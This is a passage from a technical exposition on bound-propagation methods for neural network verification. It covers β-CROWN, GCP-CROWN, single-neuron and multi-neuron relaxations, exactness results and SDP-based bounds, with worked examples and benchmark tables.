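Branch and bound produces the simplest extra constraints. When the search switches a neuron on, the subproblem gains the constraint $\hat z_{i,j}\ge 0$, and when it switches the neuron off, $\hat z_{i,j}\le 0$. CROWN can replace the ReLU by $z=\hat z$ or $z=0$ in these cases, but it has no way to use the inequality itself. Wang and colleagues add it in β-CROWN by changing one step of the pass:

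$$\hat a_i=D_i\,a_i+S_i\,\beta_i,\qquad \beta_i\ge 0 .$$

The diagonal matrix $S_i$ has the entry $-1$ for a neuron switched on, $+1$ for a neuron switched off and 0 for all others. In $D_i$, split neurons have the same entries as stable ones. The constraints have no constant term, so the multipliers affect the constant only through the biases of earlier steps. When $\beta=0$, the pass is the same as CROWN's.

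Suppose the search switches on the neuron with pre-activation $x_4=x_1-x_2$ in the two-input network, and we want an upper bound on $x_8=x_5-x_6$. Now $x_6=x_4$, so CROWN gets

$$x_8\;\le\;0.5x_3+1-x_4\;=\;-0.5x_1+1.5x_2+1\;\le\;3 .$$

This is worse than the bound of 2 before the split. The maximum lies at $x_1=-1$, $x_2=1$, where $x_4=-2$, so this input is outside the subproblem. Adding $\beta x_4$ to the right-hand side keeps the bound valid wherever $x_4\ge 0$. With $\beta=1$, the right-hand side becomes $0.5x_1+0.5x_2+1\le 2$, which is exact.

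The multipliers also expose contradictory splits. The first section's one-input network has pre-activations $t$ and $t+\tfrac12$ and output $z_{2,1}-z_{2,2}+0.8$. If the search switches the first neuron on and the second off, no input remains, because $t$ would have to be at least 0 and at most $-\tfrac12$. CROWN bounds the output $t+0.8$ by $-0.2$ all the same, and there is no neuron left to split. With multipliers, the bound is the minimum over $t$ of

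$$t+0.8-\beta_1t+\beta_2\bigl(t+\tfrac12\bigr).$$

Setting $\beta_1=1+\beta_2$ removes $t$ and leaves $0.8+\tfrac12\beta_2$, which grows without limit as $\beta_2$ increases. An unbounded dual means the subproblem has no feasible points. Branch and bound with CROWN needs an LP solver to detect such cases, whereas β-CROWN detects them without one, which makes the search complete.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed intermediate bounds, the best value over all $\alpha$ and $\beta$ equals the optimum of the LP with split constraints. The condition on intermediate bounds from the section on the dual network also applies, because that section's counterexample is a case with no splits.

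The next table gives averages over 100 properties of the CIFAR-10 Base network, with a one-hour limit per property. FSB, like BaBSR, is a rule for choosing which neuron to split.

| Bounding method | Time (s) | Subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP solver, BaBSR | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
| α-CROWN without split multipliers | 695 | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 | 208,018 | 3% |

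The comparison does not isolate the effect of $\beta$. With BaBSR, β-CROWN processed four times as many subproblems as α-CROWN in a third of the time, so part of the gain must come from a faster implementation.

### Arbitrary linear cuts: GCP-CROWN

A *cutting plane*, or cut, is an inequality that holds for every run of the network but excludes some points of the relaxation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, extended the backward pass to any set of linear cuts. Their method, GCP-CROWN, also allows cuts on the on/off variables of the exact mixed-integer program. Write $\chi_{i,j}$ for the variable that is 1 when neuron $j$ of layer $i$ is on and 0 when it is off. A set of cuts then has the form

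$$\sum_{i=2}^{k-1}\bigl(H_i\hat z_i+G_iz_i+Q_i\chi_i\bigr)\le d ,$$

with one row for each cut. Let the vector $\beta\ge 0$ hold one multiplier per cut. If the cuts don't involve $\chi$, the pass becomes

$$a_i=W_i^\top\hat a_{i+1}+G_i^\top\beta,\qquad \hat a_i=D_i\,a_i+H_i^\top\beta ,$$

and the final constant gains $-\beta^\top d$. The signs in $D_i$ are now those of the modified $a_i$. A single cut may link neurons in distant layers, in which case the same multiplier enters the pass at each of them. β-CROWN is the special case in which $H_i$ contains the entries of $S_i$ and everything else is zero.

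The cut $x_5+x_6\le 2$ shows the rule at work. In the earlier matrix pass for the upper bound on $x_{11}$, the coefficients on $x_5$ and $x_6$ were $-\tfrac32$ and $-\tfrac12$. With $\beta=\tfrac12$ they become $-1$ and 0, so the pass no longer needs the upper line at $x_6$. In terms of inequalities,

$$x_{11}\;\le\;1.5x_5+0.5x_6+2\;=\;x_5+0.5(x_5+x_6)+2\;\le\;x_5+3\;\le\;0.5x_3+4\;\le\;5 .$$

This is the true maximum, and no choice of slopes could have reached it with the same intervals.

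Cuts on $\chi$ change the upper line. The mixed-integer program replaces the upper side of the triangle by $z\le u\chi$ and $z\le\hat z-l(1-\chi)$. Weighting these two inequalities by $-l$ and $u$ cancels $\chi$ and gives back the upper side, with slope $u/(u-l)$. If the cuts contribute a term $q\chi$, with $q$ the neuron's entry in $Q_i^\top\beta$, the weights have to cancel that term as well. For an unstable neuron with $a<0$, the pass then passes on $-\pi$ instead of $s\,a$, where

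$$\pi=\frac{u\,|a|-q}{u-l},$$

clipped to the range from 0 to $|a|$. The slope of the upper line can therefore take any value between 0 and 1, as the lower slope can. (The theorem in the paper prints a plus sign before $q$, which contradicts the paper's own dual objective.) Every $\alpha$ in $[0,1]$ and $\beta\ge 0$ again gives a valid bound, so gradient steps can tune both.

To generate cuts, Zhang and colleagues run the commercial solver CPLEX on the CPU with branching disabled, while the backward passes run on the GPU. The search starts without waiting for CPLEX and adds cuts as they arrive. On the Base network, GCP-CROWN averaged 2,581 subproblems and 4 seconds, compared with 208,018 subproblems and 118 seconds for β-CROWN. Most of the difference in time comes from a few hard properties, because three timeouts account for 108 of the 118 seconds in β-CROWN's average. GCP-CROWN was the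 first verifier to solve every property in this benchmark, which also includes the Wide and Deep networks.

On the harder oval21 benchmark, at most 27 of the 30 properties can be proved, because attacks falsify the others. GCP-CROWN, which combines cuts with fast branching, proved 23 according to the paper's table and 22 according to its text. The solver Gurobi, which used cuts but branched little, proved 15 when given α-CROWN's intermediate bounds. The best tools in the 2021 competition, which branched fast but used no cuts, proved 11.

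### Tighter inequalities for a single neuron

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU as a function of its pre-activation alone. But the pre-activation is a weighted sum of several inputs, and the triangle does not account for their individual values. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) derives the convex hull of $y=\max(0,w^\top x+b)$ over a box of inputs $x$. This hull keeps the triangle's two lower sides and replaces the upper side with a family of inequalities.

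For $x_5=\max(0,x_1+x_2)$ with both inputs in $[-1,1]$, the family has two members,

$$x_5\le x_1+1,\qquad x_5\le x_2+1 .$$

The upper side of the triangle, $x_5\le 0.5(x_1+x_2)+1$, is their average. At $x_1=1$, $x_2=-1$, the triangle allows $x_5=1$, while the second inequality forces the correct value of 0. The difference between the two bounds can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. A neuron with $n$ inputs may have exponentially many inequalities, but the one that a given point violates most can be found in time linear in $n$.

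This makes the inequalities usable in a backward pass. The FastC2V algorithm first runs an ordinary backward pass with DeepPoly's lines and takes the input that attains the bound. It then runs the relaxed network forward from that input, finds the most violated inequality at each neuron, uses it as the neuron's new upper line, and repeats the backward pass. It returns the better of the two bounds.

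On the two-input network, the first pass and the forward run give the same relaxed point as before, with $x_2=1$, $x_6=1$ and $x_{10}=1.5$. These values violate $x_6\le 1-x_2$ and $x_{10}\le 2-x_6$, which become the new upper lines. With $x_9=x_7=x_5+x_6$, the second pass finds

$$x_{11}=x_9+x_{10}+1\;\le\;x_5+3\;\le\;5 .$$

Either replacement alone would have been enough. The method reached the exact maximum with one upper and one lower line per neuron and without the joint constraint on $x_5$ and $x_6$.

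Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested this against the triangle LP, solved for every neuron. They also tested OptC2V, which adds the violated inequalities to the LP and solves it again. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method verified on four of the seven networks. The last column gives the number of images on which attacks failed.

| Network | DeepPoly | Triangle LP | FastC2V | OptC2V | Upper limit |
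|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 160 | 201 | 279 | 429 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 259 | 307 | 392 | 528 | 911 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 652 | 743 | 691 | 771 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 359 | 373 | 390 | 398 | 482 |

FastC2V verified more images than the triangle LP on all seven networks except the large convolutional one. On the 9 × 200 network, it took 57 seconds per image, while the LP took 2,825. The convex relaxation barrier thus limits methods that use the triangle, and a backward pass with better linear bounds can exceed it. Results are still far from the upper limit on the fully connected networks, where even OptC2V verified little more than half of the images that survived the attacks.

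### Several neurons at once

Even the tightest inequalities for single neurons leave out relations between neurons in the same layer. Multi-neuron relaxations such as kPoly and PRIMA compute joint constraints for small groups of neurons. GCP-CROWN can represent these constraints as cuts with non-zero entries in $H_i$ and $G_i$ for a single layer $i$.

An alternative to adding constraints is to split a neuron into its active and inactive cases, because the neuron is linear in each case and needs no triangle. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN, stopped early, with relaxations that add constraints beyond the triangle. On a small convolutional MNIST network, PRIMA verified 59.8% of the images in 42 seconds each, and β-CROWN verified 72.7% in 7 seconds each. Attacks showed that at most 73.2% could be verified. A single DeepPoly pass verified 15.8%. On this network, solving many subproblems using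 only triangles was more effective than using a tighter relaxation of the whole problem.

Shmuel and Katz reduce the work by adding joint constraints for only a few neurons. They choose these neurons with branch-and-bound splitting rules, because those rules are already designed to find neurons with loose bounds. All other neurons keep one upper and one lower line with tunable slopes. The framework requires only that the constraints imply the final bounds, and it does not prescribe a backward pass to compute them. Because the joint constraints are linear, GCP-CROWN's rule could carry them back. The new version of Marabou solved more queries than the basic version and took 17% less time on the paper's benchmarks, which are fully connected MNIST networks.

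### Which functions the relaxations can analyse exactly

A loose bound may be due to how a network represents a function. For example, DeepPoly gives a lower bound of $-0.5$ on $[-1,1]$ for the earlier function $0.5|t|$ when it is written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t+1)+0.5$. When the function is written as $0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)+0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$, DeepPoly gives the exact range on every interval if the lower slopes are 0.

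Baader and colleagues therefore ask which functions have at least one network that a given relaxation analyses exactly on every input box. For piecewise-linear functions of one variable, they find:

- Interval arithmetic can handle all monotone functions but not all convex ones.
- DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope of 0 or 1 can handle all monotone and all convex functions. So can the triangle, which also admits exponentially more networks for the convex ones.
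- Multi-neuron relaxations can handle every such function with a single hidden layer. Whether the triangle can do so with any number of layers is an open question in the paper.

With two or more inputs, the triangle fails even for functions that are both convex and monotone, such as the first section's $\max(x,y)$. On $[0,1]^2$, writing this function as $y+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$ and using the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1.

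The result does not extend to Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' inequalities, which Baader and colleagues class with the multi-neuron relaxations because the inequalities consider several inputs jointly. On this box, they include $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)\le 1-y$, and adding $y$ to both sides gives the correct upper bound of 1 on the network's output. The inequalities give exact bounds for this network on every box, because they describe the convex hull of the points $(x, y, \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y))$ and the output is linear in these three coordinates.

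### Quadratic constraints

For $\ell_2$ balls, much of the looseness comes from enclosing the ball in a box. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ball as a constraint. It derives its bound from *semidefinite programming*, which optimises over matrices without negative eigenvalues and can represent products of variables.

Suppose that a layer's pre-activations lie in a ball with centre $m$ and radius $\rho$. The pass keeps its coefficients $a$ and $\hat a$ and replaces only the constant:

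$$a^\top z\;\ge\;\hat a^\top\hat z-\tfrac12\Bigl(\kappa\bigl(\rho^2-\|m\|_2^2\bigr)+\tfrac1\kappa\|\phi\|_2^2\Bigr),$$

with $\phi_j=\min(a_j-\hat a_j-\kappa m_j,\;\hat a_j+\kappa m_j,\;0)$. The number $\kappa>0$ is the multiplier of the ball constraint, and every positive value gives a valid bound. There is one such multiplier per layer, where a standard semidefinite relaxation has a matrix with $n^2$ entries for $n$ neurons.

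For a lower bound on $-\sum_jz_j$ over $n$ neurons with $m=0$, the box gives every neuron the range $[-\rho,\rho]$, so each upper line has slope $\tfrac12$ and the constants add up to $-n\rho/2$. In the new formula, every $\phi_j$ is $-\tfrac12$, and the best $\kappa$ gives the constant $-\sqrt n\,\rho/2$. For 100 neurons and $\rho=1$, the constant improves from $-50$ to $-5$. This factor of $\sqrt n$ is the largest improvement the method can achieve for a ball centred at 0.

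On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of the images under $\ell_2$ perturbations, compared with 2.5% for α-CROWN and 5.0% for β-CROWN. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, which limit how much each layer can stretch a perturbation, verified 47.5%. So the standard passes failed mostly because of the box, not because the problem was difficult. Chiu and colleagues report that SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image.

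In *(DNN)²*, Zhang and colleagues use a matrix relaxation instead of a backward pass. For a neuron with pre-activation $\hat z$ and output $z$, both $z$ and $z-\hat z$ are non-negative, and for an exact ReLU their product is 0. The relaxation collects the products of all these variables in one matrix, which must have no negative eigenvalues and no negative entries. The requirement on the entries makes the relaxation *doubly non-negative* and tighter than the usual semidefinite relaxation.

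The method solves the relaxation by writing the matrix as the product of a two-column matrix and its transpose, then optimising the two-column matrix directly. In the paper's timing test, solution time grew roughly linearly with network size, while a standard interior-point solver's time grew cubically. But the smaller problem is non-convex, and a local optimum may lie above the relaxation's minimum, in which case its value is not a valid lower bound. The method therefore has to find multipliers that certify global optimality. A backward pass doesn't need this step because its result is always dual feasible.
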